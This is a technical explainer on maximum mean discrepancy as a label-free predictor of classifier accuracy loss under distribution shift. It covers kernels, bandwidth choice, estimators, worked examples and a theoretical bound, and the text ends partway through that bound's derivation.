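# Maximum mean discrepancy as a predictor of accuracy loss under distribution shift

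## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a statistical distance between two samples. It compares their average representations under a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are, and is usually used to test whether the samples come from the same distribution. Machine learning researchers have also tried to use it to predict the accuracy a classifier tends to lose on data that differ from its training data. Measuring that loss directly requires correct answers (labels) for the new data, and these are often expensive or missing. MMD needs no labels, so if it rose with the loss, anyone with a batch of unlabelled inputs could estimate how badly a classifier was doing on them.

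For example, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, includes microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals. The classifier receives a small patch of tissue and outputs "tumour" or "no tumour". The training set, described in detail in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021), holds 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and the test set holds 85,054 patches from a different one. A standard network reached 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new hospital. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied widely across repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

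Koh and colleagues could compute the 70.3% only because pathologists had already annotated the new hospital's slides. A hospital that had just bought the classifier would have images but no annotations, and would still want to know whether to expect 93% or 70% accuracy.

The training data come from the source distribution and the new data from the target distribution. Source accuracy is a model's accuracy on held-out source data, and target accuracy is its accuracy on target data. The accuracy gap is source accuracy minus target accuracy, here 22.9 points. The gap can be negative, since a model sometimes does better on the target data. A deep network turns each input into a vector of activations before it assigns a class. These activations are the input's features, and they usually come from the layer just before the output. Most work on MMD and accuracy compares features rather than raw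 pixels.

Koh and colleagues point out that the gap mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the target data. Their example is a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Densely planted wheat is hard for any model, so if the target region plants more densely, accuracy there would be lower even for a model trained on that region's own images. The comparison behind the 22.9 points in the hospital case does not control for this. There is no obvious reason for a distance between source and target to track the part of the gap that comes from difficulty.

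### Kinds of shift

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its label, $p$ the source distribution and $q$ the target distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) expresses the two standard restricted forms of shift as factorisations of $q$.

Under covariate shift, $q(x,y) = q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, so the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. A hospital that stains its slides a different shade of purple produces roughly this kind of shift. Earlier work on similar images suggests that staining accounts for most of the variation between hospitals.

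Under label shift, $q(x,y) = q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. The class frequencies change, while each class looks the same as before. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of tumour patches and 85% of healthy patches right. On a balanced source set its accuracy is 90%. At a hospital where one patch in ten contains tumour it is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 85 = 86%. Four points have gone although the classifier treats every individual patch exactly as it did before. (The published hospital data rule this out by construction, because all the sets have equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches.)

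Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. If the new hospital's pathologists count a few isolated cancer cells as tumour and the old hospital's did not, identical images can have different labels at the two hospitals. If only $p(y \mid x)$ changes, the inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, so the true MMD between them is zero even though accuracy falls.

This last case is a problem for any method that works without target labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows formally, for one such task, that if the shift is unrestricted, unlabelled target data can determine the distribution of the features to any precision without determining how the labels depend on them. Guarantees need an assumption that relates the target to the source. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026),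 the usual assumption in performance estimation is that $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed. Unlabelled data alone cannot confirm this, and a real move between hospitals could easily involve all of these changes at once.

### Detecting, ranking and estimating

People use MMD on shifted data for three different purposes, and success at one is often mistaken for success at another.

Detection tests whether the source and target distributions differ, and its output is an alarm or a p-value. Given enough data, a good test will pick up a difference too small to matter, so a confident detection does not mean the shift is large, let alone harmful. Rabanser and colleagues, who tried MMD alongside simpler tests, trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. Their procedure correctly flagged the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.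 It also flagged a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured the difference between detecting a shift and detecting harm. They studied networks pretrained to classify tabular data, on 14 shifts whose accuracy gaps ranged from −9.4 points (accuracy rose) to 83.5. They called a shift harmful if the gap exceeded 4.8 points, a threshold they derived from a bound on sampling error. They set each detector to give a false alarm on 5% of unshifted batches. The MMD detector then fired essentially every time on five of the seven harmless shifts, including the one where accuracy rose by 9.4 points, but only 68% of the time on a shift that lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. These results are strong evidence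 against using MMD as an alarm for harm. They are weaker evidence about whether the size of MMD predicts accuracy loss, because an alarm doesn't record how far the statistic exceeded its threshold.

False alarms also cause practical problems when a detector runs on batch after batch. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which tests MMD and four other detectors, describes engineers who start to ignore or disable their monitors.

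Ranking means ordering several shifts by how much they reduce accuracy. For a hospital group with the budget to annotate slides at two of its ten sites, a correct ranking would be enough, and it would matter little whether accuracy at the worst site is 70% or 60%.

Estimation asks for target accuracy in percentage points. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, describe the task as predicting how a model behaves on an unlabelled test set that differs from its training data. An MMD of 0.3 is not an accuracy, so something has to convert it. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, do this with a regression:

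1. Collect several shifted datasets that do have labels. Compute the distance from the source data to each, and record the accuracy gap on each.
2. Fit a function, in their main experiments a straight line, that gives the gap from the distance.
3. For a new unlabelled dataset, compute the distance, read off the predicted gap and subtract it from the source accuracy.

Here, "without labels" means without labels for the new dataset. The calibration sets still need labels, and the quality of the estimate depends on how closely the calibration shifts resemble the new shift.

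### Correlation and error

Predictions are usually scored with one or more of four measures. Let $m_i$ be the MMD for case $i$ and $a_i$ the true accuracy, with means $\bar m$ and $\bar a$.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson formula applied to ranks, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree. Both correlations range from −1 to 1. Many papers square MMD, which changes the Pearson correlation but not the Spearman correlation, as long as the MMD values are not negative. Some papers also transform the accuracy scale to get a straighter line, which has the same effect on the two correlations.

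R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a fitted predictor explains. When a straight line is scored on the same points it was fitted to, R² equals $r^2$. Mean absolute error is the average of $|\hat a_i - a_i|$, where $\hat a_i$ is the estimated accuracy. It is the only one of the four measures in percentage points, and the one that hospital staff would understand.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A model has a source accuracy of 90%. Its owner has found that accuracy falls by 5 points for each 0.1 of MMD on some calibration shifts, and applies that rule to four new test sets.

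| Test set | MMD | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| B | 0.2 | 80 | 62 | 18 |
| C | 0.3 | 75 | 58 | 17 |
| D | 0.4 | 70 | 46 | 24 |

MMD orders the four data points perfectly by true accuracy (Spearman correlation −1), and the Pearson correlation is −0.98. A new line fitted to them would have an R² of 0.96 and a mean absolute error of 1.4 points, but fitting it requires the true accuracies, which nobody has at deployment. The owner's existing rule is off by 18.5 points on average, and reporting only the correlations would leave out this error and make the predictor look nearly flawless. The rule is still better than assuming no loss, which would be off by 31 points.

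Something similar happens with real data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new test set, but their order hardly changed. Original accuracy was therefore excellent for ranking the models but poor for estimating each model's new accuracy. Multiplying original accuracy by 1.11 and subtracting 20.2 points removes most of the error, but finding this correction required labels on the new test set.

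### Three experimental designs

A correlation needs many points, and studies differ in what a point is.

In one design, a single fixed network is tested on many shifted datasets. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls this dataset-centric evaluation. All the distances are measured in the same feature space, and source accuracy is constant, so predicting the accuracy gap is equivalent to predicting target accuracy. This design is the closest to the hospital's question, but its weakness is the choice of test sets. ImageNet-C, a popular collection, applies 19 types of corruption at five severities to the same images. Increasing the blur both shifts the features and lowers accuracy, so a good correlation may come in large part from differences in severity.

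In what Deng and colleagues call model-centric evaluation, the source and target data stay fixed and the networks vary. MMD on raw inputs is useless here because it is the same for every network. MMD on features does vary, but each network has its own feature space, so a larger value may reflect how the network spreads out its features and have little to do with its errors. Source accuracy also varies between networks.

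When a study uses many pairs of training and test sets, each point is a model trained on one dataset and tested on another. Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, trained a fault detector at each of eight relays on a simulated power network and tested each detector at the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs. The trained network, the feature space, the source accuracy and the difficulty of the target data can all change from point to point. The 56 points are also not independent, because they came from eight trained networks and eight sets of measurements.

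Whether a larger MMD goes with lower accuracy can depend on whether the comparison is across shifts or across models. Suppose model A scores 80% on a mild shift and 70% on a severe one, at MMDs of 0.1 and 0.2, while model B scores 90% and 85% on the same shifts, at MMDs of 0.3 and 0.5. Each model is less accurate on the shift where its MMD is larger, but on each shift the model with the larger MMD is more accurate. Across all four points, the Pearson correlation between MMD and accuracy is about +0.49.

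Deng and colleagues found such reversals in practice, though for scores computed from a model's predictions and not for MMD. One of their scores measures how evenly the predictions spread over the classes, and a higher value should mean higher accuracy. Across the corrupted test sets of ImageNet-C, it reached an R² of 0.873, averaged over five networks. Despite this high R², the Spearman correlation was −0.554 when they used the score to rank many models on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. This is probably partly because ImageNet-A is so unusual, since the same score had a positive correlation on the other five ImageNet test sets.

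### Which sign counts as success

Performance is expected to worsen as MMD increases, so MMD should correlate negatively with accuracy and positively with error or the accuracy gap. A correlation with the opposite sign is a reversal. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues report one such reversal, a negative correlation between squared MMD and the rate of false alarms. Sign conventions vary between papers. Deng and colleagues, for instance, flip the sign for scores that should fall as accuracy rises, so that a higher correlation always means better agreement. R² has no sign, so a strong reversal can also produce a high R².

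When the models vary, whether MMD counts as a good predictor can depend on whether the outcome is accuracy loss or target accuracy. Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 95% on the source data to 80% on the target, and another's falls from 80% to 72%. The first loses more accuracy but is still more accurate on the target. If it also has the larger MMD, then MMD ranks the two networks correctly by accuracy loss, but someone who chose the network with the smaller MMD for the new hospital would get the less accurate one.

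## Computing maximum mean discrepancy on network features

Computing MMD for a trained network and a new batch of data takes five steps:

1. Choose a layer of the network.
2. Run a source sample and a target sample through the network, and record one feature vector per input at that layer.
3. Choose a kernel and, if it has one, a bandwidth, which is the distance over which similarity fades.
4. Average the kernel's similarity score over pairs of source vectors, over pairs of target vectors, and over mixed pairs with one vector from each sample.
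5. Add the two within-sample averages and subtract twice the mixed average.

The result is the squared MMD. When both samples have the same distribution, a source vector is on average as similar to target vectors as to other source vectors, so the squared MMD is near zero. When the samples lie apart, the average similarity between source and target vectors drops and MMD rises. Choosing the layer, kernel and bandwidth is harder than the calculation because these choices change the result, and the usual rules for them come from hypothesis testing, where the size of MMD doesn't need to be interpretable on its own.

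### The layer and the features

Maximum mean discrepancy is usually computed on features from the layer just before the output. The classifier's predictions are a simple function of these features, so a shift that doesn't change the feature distribution doesn't change the distribution of predictions either. Raw pixels can differ between hospitals in many ways that the trained network is insensitive to.

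Many layers produce a grid or sequence of vectors for each input, which the analyst has to reduce to one vector. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors from a network that controls a robot arm. *Deep learning driven framework for optimization of polycrystalline microstructures* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) concatenates the grid into one long vector, using a network that predicts how copper with a given grain structure responds to an impact. Averaging gives shorter vectors but discards most of the information about where in the input something appeared.

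The choice of layer can also make MMD look like a better predictor than it is. Gupta and colleagues chose their layer partly because MMD computed there corresponded closely to the network's prediction error. This is sensible for a monitoring tool, but a deep network has many layers, and one may match the errors best by luck. The match therefore needs to be checked on data that wasn't used to choose the layer.

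The choice of features can strongly affect how well MMD tracks the quality of a model's output. In *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025) computed MMD between real graphs (nodes joined by edges) and graphs generated by a network throughout its training, using several numerical descriptions of a graph. On one dataset, the correlation between lower MMD and a higher share of valid graphs was 0.85 with one description and 0.05 with another.

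The network has to stay in the same frozen state for both samples. Some networks contain batch normalisation, which standardises activations using a mean and spread. If it takes these from the target batch, it removes part of the shift before MMD is computed.

### Kernels and mean embeddings

The most common kernel is the Gaussian, which gives two feature vectors $x$ and $x'$ the similarity score

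$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the vectors and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. Identical vectors score 1, vectors one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and vectors three bandwidths apart score 0.01.

If $x$ stays fixed and the other argument varies, the kernel traces out a bump centred on $x$. Averaging the bumps of all the vectors in a distribution gives the distribution's mean embedding, $\mu_p(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,k(x,t)$. It is a smoothed picture of where the features lie. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that MMD is the distance between two such embeddings:

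$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q) = \lVert \mu_p-\mu_q\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y) + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the source and target distributions of the features, $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $p$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $q$. The distance is measured in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions that the kernel generates. Expanding the square gives three averages of scalar kernel values, which can be computed without handling the functions themselves.

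The name comes from an equivalent definition of MMD as the largest value of a function's mean under $p$ minus its mean under $q$, over all functions in that space with norm at most 1. The limit on the norm rules out functions that change too sharply. The function that achieves the largest difference is called the witness function. It is proportional to $\mu_p-\mu_q$, so it is high where source features are denser and low where target features are denser.

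A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) describes the embedding as a lossless map under mild conditions. With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The linear kernel, the dot product $x\cdot x'$, is not characteristic because its embedding keeps only the mean. For example, if half the source features are −1 and half are 1, while every target feature is 0, the linear kernel gives an MMD of zero.

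A characteristic kernel guarantees that MMD is positive whenever the feature distributions differ, but not that it is larger for the differences that cause errors, so the guarantee is of limited use for predicting accuracy.

### Two estimators and a worked example

With $m$ source vectors $x_i$ and $n$ target vectors $y_j$, the unbiased estimator of the squared MMD is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

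and the biased estimator is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_b = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The biased and unbiased estimators of squared MMD differ only in whether the within-sample averages include each vector's similarity to itself, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel. Including it biases the estimate upwards and keeps it from going below zero. The unbiased estimator leaves it out and is right on average, but it can be negative when the true value is near zero.

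Suppose a network has a single feature, which equals 0 and 1 on two source inputs and 2 and 3 on two target inputs. With a Gaussian kernel and $\sigma=1$, the similarity is 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3.

The source pair and the target pair are each at distance 1, so both unbiased within-sample averages are 0.607. The four mixed pairs are at distances 2, 3, 1 and 2, so their average similarity is (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222. The unbiased squared MMD is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.769. For the biased version, each within-sample average becomes (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803, and the result is 1.162.

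The witness function gives the same result. Before it is scaled to norm 1, its values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.730, 0.432, −0.432 and −0.730. Its mean is 0.581 on the source and −0.581 on the target, a difference of 1.162.

Repeating the calculation with other bandwidths gives very different numbers:

| Bandwidth σ | Unbiased squared MMD | Biased squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.769 | 1.162 |
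| 10 | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.00035 | 0.00040 |

Every row uses the same two samples, which do not overlap at all, yet the value of 0.034 looks like a small shift. A much milder shift, with target features 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 3, gives an unbiased estimate of 0.039 at $\sigma=1$. An MMD reported without its bandwidth is therefore almost useless for judging the size of the shift.

### Choosing the bandwidth

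The kernel value for any two distinct points approaches 0 as the bandwidth $\sigma$ shrinks and 1 as it grows, so the unbiased estimate goes to zero at both extremes. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues use a heuristic that sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. In the example, the six pairwise distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the median is 1.5 and the unbiased squared MMD is 0.722.

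This median heuristic is useful mainly because real features have many dimensions. According to *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015), the median squared distance is roughly twice the sum of the variances of the individual features. For 2,048 features with a variance of 1 each, that gives a squared distance of 4,096 and a bandwidth of 64. With $\sigma=1$ instead, the typical similarity would be $e^{-2048}$, which a computer rounds to zero. In simulations on Gaussian data in *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020), the median heuristic rose from an average of about 10 in 100 dimensions to about 14 in 200.

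Most of the evidence for the median heuristic concerns a test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) finds that, for a shift in the mean, power does not depend on the bandwidth once the bandwidth grows at least as fast as the square root of the dimension. The heuristic meets that condition, and smaller bandwidths usually did worse.

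This robustness doesn't extend to predicting accuracy. In the example, raising $\sigma$ from 10 to 100 divides MMD² by about 100. The test's threshold shrinks along with it, so the test result stays the same, but a line fitted to predict accuracy from MMD² at $\sigma=10$ would be useless at $\sigma=100$.

Pooling causes a subtler problem. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) proves that the heuristic settles on a fixed value as the samples grow, so random variation in $\sigma$ is a minor worry with plenty of data. But that fixed value depends on the target distribution as well as the source. If an analyst recomputes the pooled median for each target set, every set gets its own kernel. Moving the two target points further away shows what can happen:

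| Target features | Pooled median σ | Squared MMD at pooled σ | Squared MMD at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 1.5 | 0.722 | 0.769 |
| 10, 11 | 9.5 | 0.839 | 1.213 |
| 100, 101 | 99.5 | 0.793 | 1.213 |

With the pooled bandwidth, the estimate drops from the second-to-last row to the last, even though the target has moved ten times further away. The last column sets the bandwidth to the median distance within the source sample only, which is 1. This keeps the kernel constant and avoids the drop, but the estimate stops rising once the mixed similarities reach zero. For comparing many target sets under one network, fixing the bandwidth from source data looks like the better default, as long as the value is large enough to delay this saturation.

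*Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* also mentions a more principled method, choosing the bandwidth that maximises test power. This method has the same drawbacks for predicting accuracy, because it optimises for detecting shift and can give a different kernel for each target set.

### Other kernels

The Laplacian kernel, $\exp(-d/\sigma)$, is also characteristic and decays more slowly with distance than the Gaussian. At ten bandwidths its value is about 0.00005, while the Gaussian's is about $10^{-22}$. The rational quadratic kernel, $(1+d^2/2\alpha\sigma^2)^{-\alpha}$, decays even more slowly, and with $\alpha=1$ its value at the same distance is about 0.02. It is a weighted mixture of Gaussian kernels with many bandwidths, so a poor choice of $\sigma$ matters less.

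The energy distance has no bandwidth. It is twice the average distance $d$ between points from different samples, minus the average distance within each sample. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) connects statistics of this type to MMD. Using $-d$ as the kernel in the formula for the squared MMD gives the energy distance exactly. For the three target sets in the last table, the energy distance is 2, 18 and 198, so it neither saturates nor reverses.

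Polynomial kernels, $(x\cdot x'+c)^r$, have no length scale and compare the moments of the features up to order $r$. Gretton and colleagues point out that a degree-two polynomial cannot separate distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Higher degrees detect more kinds of difference but give a lot of weight to a few large activations.

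The energy distance has no bandwidth, but it still depends on the scale of the features, so multiplying every feature by ten multiplies the distance by ten. Theory does not establish which kernel should follow accuracy most closely, though experiments on text have compared several directly.

### Sample size and cost

The biased estimator's upward push depends on the number of inputs. For a Gaussian kernel and $n$ vectors in each sample, the expected excess is

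$$\frac{1-\bar k_p}{n}+\frac{1-\bar k_q}{n},$$

where $\bar k_p$ and $\bar k_q$ are the average similarities between different vectors within the source and within the target. If both are 0.6, a plausible figure under the median heuristic, the excess is 0.027 with 30 vectors per sample and 0.0008 with 1,000. A hospital that sends 30 patches will therefore appear further from the source than one that sends 1,000, even if their slides have the same distribution. Using the same number of inputs from every test set largely avoids this.

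The unbiased estimator removes the upward bias but not the random variation. Krimmel and colleagues examined both problems in benchmarks for graph generators, which usually contain only 20 to 40 test graphs. At that size, bias dominated the biased estimates, and the unbiased estimates varied so much between subsamples that comparisons between generators were unreliable. The researchers recommend using unbiased estimates and larger samples, and reporting the variance across subsamples. They note that their own procedure takes the largest MMD over several bandwidths, so the final figure is biased even though each individual estimate is unbiased.

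Gretton and colleagues prove that the estimation error in MMD shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The result assumes independent inputs, but neighbouring patches from one slide resemble each other, so 1,000 patches from five slides provide much less information about a hospital than 1,000 patches from 500 slides.

More data also cost more to process, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. With 10,000 vectors in each sample there are about 200 million distinct pairs. Gretton and colleagues offer a cheaper estimator that visits each vector only once. It takes two source vectors and two target vectors at a time, computes

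$$k(x_1,x_2)+k(y_1,y_2)-k(x_1,y_2)-k(x_2,y_1),$$

and averages the results over the whole sample. Its cost grows only in proportion to the sample size, and it is still unbiased, but it has a higher variance. In the worked example it gives either 0.595 or 0.942, depending on how the vectors happen to be ordered. The full estimate, 0.769, is the average of the two.

### From MMD to a p-value

A permutation test checks whether an observed MMD is larger than chance would produce. It pools the source and target vectors, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes MMD. This is repeated many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled values at least as large as the observed one.

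There are three ways to split the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 into two pairs. At $\sigma=1$, the actual split, which pairs 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, gives 0.769. Pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives −0.645, and pairing 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 gives −0.124. The three values average zero, as they should for an unbiased estimator when the grouping is arbitrary. The actual split gives the largest value, so the p-value is 1/3. Moving the target points farther away would not lower it, because there are only three splits.

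The pooled median heuristic suits this test well because shuffling does not change the pooled sample. The bandwidth therefore stays the same, and the similarities need to be calculated only once.

Gretton and colleagues also derive thresholds that need no shuffling and hold for any distribution, but these are very conservative. For 1,000 vectors per sample, a kernel with values between 0 and 1, and a 5% false-alarm rate, the biased MMD has to reach 0.154 to indicate a shift. It would typically be about 0.03 if there were no shift and the average similarity were 0.6.

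A p-value is a poor substitute for MMD when the aim is to predict accuracy. A statistically significant shift may not be harmful, and the p-value depends on the sample size as well as the size of the shift. With 99 shuffles, plus the actual grouping, the p-value also cannot fall below 0.01, so every large shift gets the same score and the analyst cannot rank them.

### Comparing values between networks

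Multiplying every feature in the last layer by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged. But in the worked example, the features become 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the unbiased squared MMD at $\sigma=1$ drops from 0.769 to practically zero.

If all of a network's features are multiplied by ten, the median heuristic makes the bandwidth ten times larger too, so the MMD stays the same. The heuristic doesn't correct for differences in scale between individual features. A highly variable feature that the output layer barely uses can dominate the distances, raise the bandwidth and hide shifts in the features that matter. If only one of two networks has such a feature, they can make the same predictions on every input and still have different MMDs. Layers of a single network also differ in how many features they have and how widely these vary, so a larger MMD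 at one layer doesn't mean that the shift is worse there.

Krimmel and colleagues draw the same conclusion for different descriptions of a graph. Normalised kernels keep the squared MMD between 0 and 2, but the meaning of a value in that range still depends on the kernel.

A common fix is to measure an in-distribution baseline. The analyst computes MMD between two separate samples of held-out source data, using the same network, layer, kernel, bandwidth and sample sizes as for the target. The target's score is its MMD divided by the baseline, or minus the baseline. Work on networks that predict strain fields in materials uses this kind of baseline.

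Subtracting the baseline removes most of the bias, since both estimates are too high by roughly the same amount. The scale of the difference still depends on the bandwidth. In the example, with a baseline of zero, the change would be 0.769 at one bandwidth and 0.034 at another.

Dividing the target MMD by the baseline MMD cancels any factor that multiplies both, such as the scale of the features under a linear kernel. But the baseline compares two source samples, which have the same distribution, so its true value is zero and the estimate consists entirely of sampling error. An unbiased estimate can be negative or almost zero, which makes the ratio meaningless. A biased estimate is positive but shrinks as the samples grow, so the same shift produces a larger ratio. Suppose the true squared MMD of a target set is 0.02 and the average similarities are again 0.6. With 30 vectors per sample,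 the expected values are 0.047 for the target and 0.027 for the baseline, a ratio of about 1.8. With 1,000 vectors, they are 0.0208 and 0.0008, a ratio of 26.

Dividing by the MMD for an actual shift, instead of for a null baseline, avoids a denominator near zero, but the ratio still depends on the bandwidth. In the worked example, the squared MMD for target features 2 and 3 is about 20 times that for target features 1 and 2 at $\sigma=1$, but only 7 times at $\sigma=10$.

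Krimmel and colleagues object to MMD in graph generation mainly because it lacks an absolute scale, is sensitive to the kernel and features, and has bias and variance in small samples. These objections also apply to ratios, and the variance gets worse because a ratio contains two noisy estimates. Krimmel and colleagues replace MMD with a classifier trained to tell real graphs from generated ones, and they convert its success into a score from 0 to 1 that is comparable between descriptions. This score can saturate too, and they stopped their tests on increasingly damaged graphs once it exceeded 0.95. Within that range, MMD ranked the amounts of damage about as well as the new score did, so its lack of an absolute scale apparently did little harm as long as the features and kernel stayed fixed.

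By the same reasoning, dividing by a baseline or subtracting it changes neither the Pearson nor the Spearman correlation with accuracy when one network is tested on many shifts with equal sample sizes, because every target set has the same baseline. With equal sample sizes, a baseline can change the correlations only when the network, layer or kernel varies.

### Choices in three recent studies

Three studies from 2026 show how much practice varies. Ruiz and colleagues trained a robot policy on a series of tasks and used MMD to compare its features on familiar scenes with those on altered ones, such as scenes with different lighting or camera positions. Gupta and colleagues used MMD to flag copper designs for which their network's predictions might be unreliable. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026)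 used it to decide when to retrain a classifier that distinguishes families of Android malware.

| Study | Features | Samples | Bandwidth | Quantity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz and colleagues | Averaged activations at three points in the network | Familiar against altered scenes, 6 to 12 frames per robot run | Median over both samples, recomputed each time | Unbiased squared MMD |
| Gupta and colleagues | One intermediate layer | One new input against 640 training inputs, averaged over 100 inputs | Median over training inputs, fixed | Squared MMD, with a threshold of 0.55 |
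| Berruz Chungata and colleagues | 470 raw input numbers | 50 programs against the previous 50 | Median distance between pairs | Permutation p-value |

Ruiz and colleagues limited the number of frames because successive frames of a robot's movement are nearly identical. They treat values near zero as no gap, which is correct for an unbiased estimate. However, a few of their comparisons had only four altered scenes, which gives between 24 and 48 feature vectors if each scene contributes one run. Krimmel and colleagues found MMD unreliable at about that sample size.

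They also report that MMD varied across training stages and tasks in a similar pattern for every alteration, with average correlations between 0.67 and 0.77. Some of this agreement may come from the measurement, because at a given stage and task, MMD for every alteration is computed with the same network and the same familiar scenes. So anything that inflates MMD in that feature space inflates it for all the alterations.

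Unusually, Gupta and colleagues' scores are not near zero when there is no shift. Each score is computed from a single new input and the training set, so the within-target average is that input's similarity to itself, which is 1. For an input from the training distribution, the expected score is 1 minus the average similarity between training inputs. If most distances are close to the median, this is about 0.4, and the largest possible score is about 1.6. Their threshold of 0.55 is therefore not far above the score expected without a shift. Averaging 100 such scores also differs from computing one MMD for the 100 inputs together, because the average ignores how similar the new inputs are to one another.

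The threshold, set using known errors, is the largest score at which every test design up to that score had an error below 7%. No error in the plotted comparison exceeded 8%, so the threshold separates good predictions from slightly worse ones and gives little information about where the network would fail badly.

Berruz Chungata and colleagues compute the distance on raw inputs without using the classifier, so a change that the classifier ignores can trigger retraining just as easily as one that makes it less accurate. Their printed formula for the "unbiased" estimator leaves out each vector's similarity to itself but still divides by $n^2$ instead of $n(n-1)$. With batches of 50 and an average similarity of 0.6, this lowers the squared MMD by about 0.024. The p-value hardly changes, because the values computed after shuffling the data are too low by nearly the same amount. They ran an existing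 software package, so the error may be only in the printed formula. If someone used that formula to relate the raw squared MMD to accuracy, their values would have an offset that changed with the batch size.

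## Why the discrepancy can limit the loss of accuracy, and when it cannot

Under some assumptions, MMD gives an upper bound on how much accuracy a classifier can lose on the target data. This bound is the main theoretical reason to expect MMD and accuracy loss to be related. The proof is short, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions.

### Deriving the bound

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss on an input with features $x$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $f(x)$ is the chance that the classifier gets such an input wrong. The average of $f$ over the source distribution $p$ is then the source error, and its average over the target distribution $q$ is the target error. The difference between them is the accuracy gap.

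Suppose $f$ belongs to the kernel's function space. This space has an inner product $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$, which works like the dot product of ordinary vectors. It also has a norm $\lVert f\rVert$, which is larger for functions that take large values or change sharply.

1. In this space, taking the inner product of $f$ with the kernel bump centred on $x$ returns the value of $f$ at $x$, so $f(x)=\langle f,k(x,\cdot)\rangle$.
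2. Averaging over the source replaces the single bump with the mean embedding: $\mathbb{E}_p f=\langle f,\mu_p\rangle$. Likewise, $\mathbb{E}_q f=\langle f,\mu_q\rangle$.
3. Subtracting gives $\mathbb{E}_q f-\mathbb{E}_p f=\langle f,\mu_q-\mu_p\rangle$.
4. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and the norm of $\mu_q-\mu_p$ is the MMD. Therefore

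$$|\mathbb{E}_q f-\mathbb{E}_p f|\le \lVert f\rVert\cdot \mathrm{MMD}(p,q).$$

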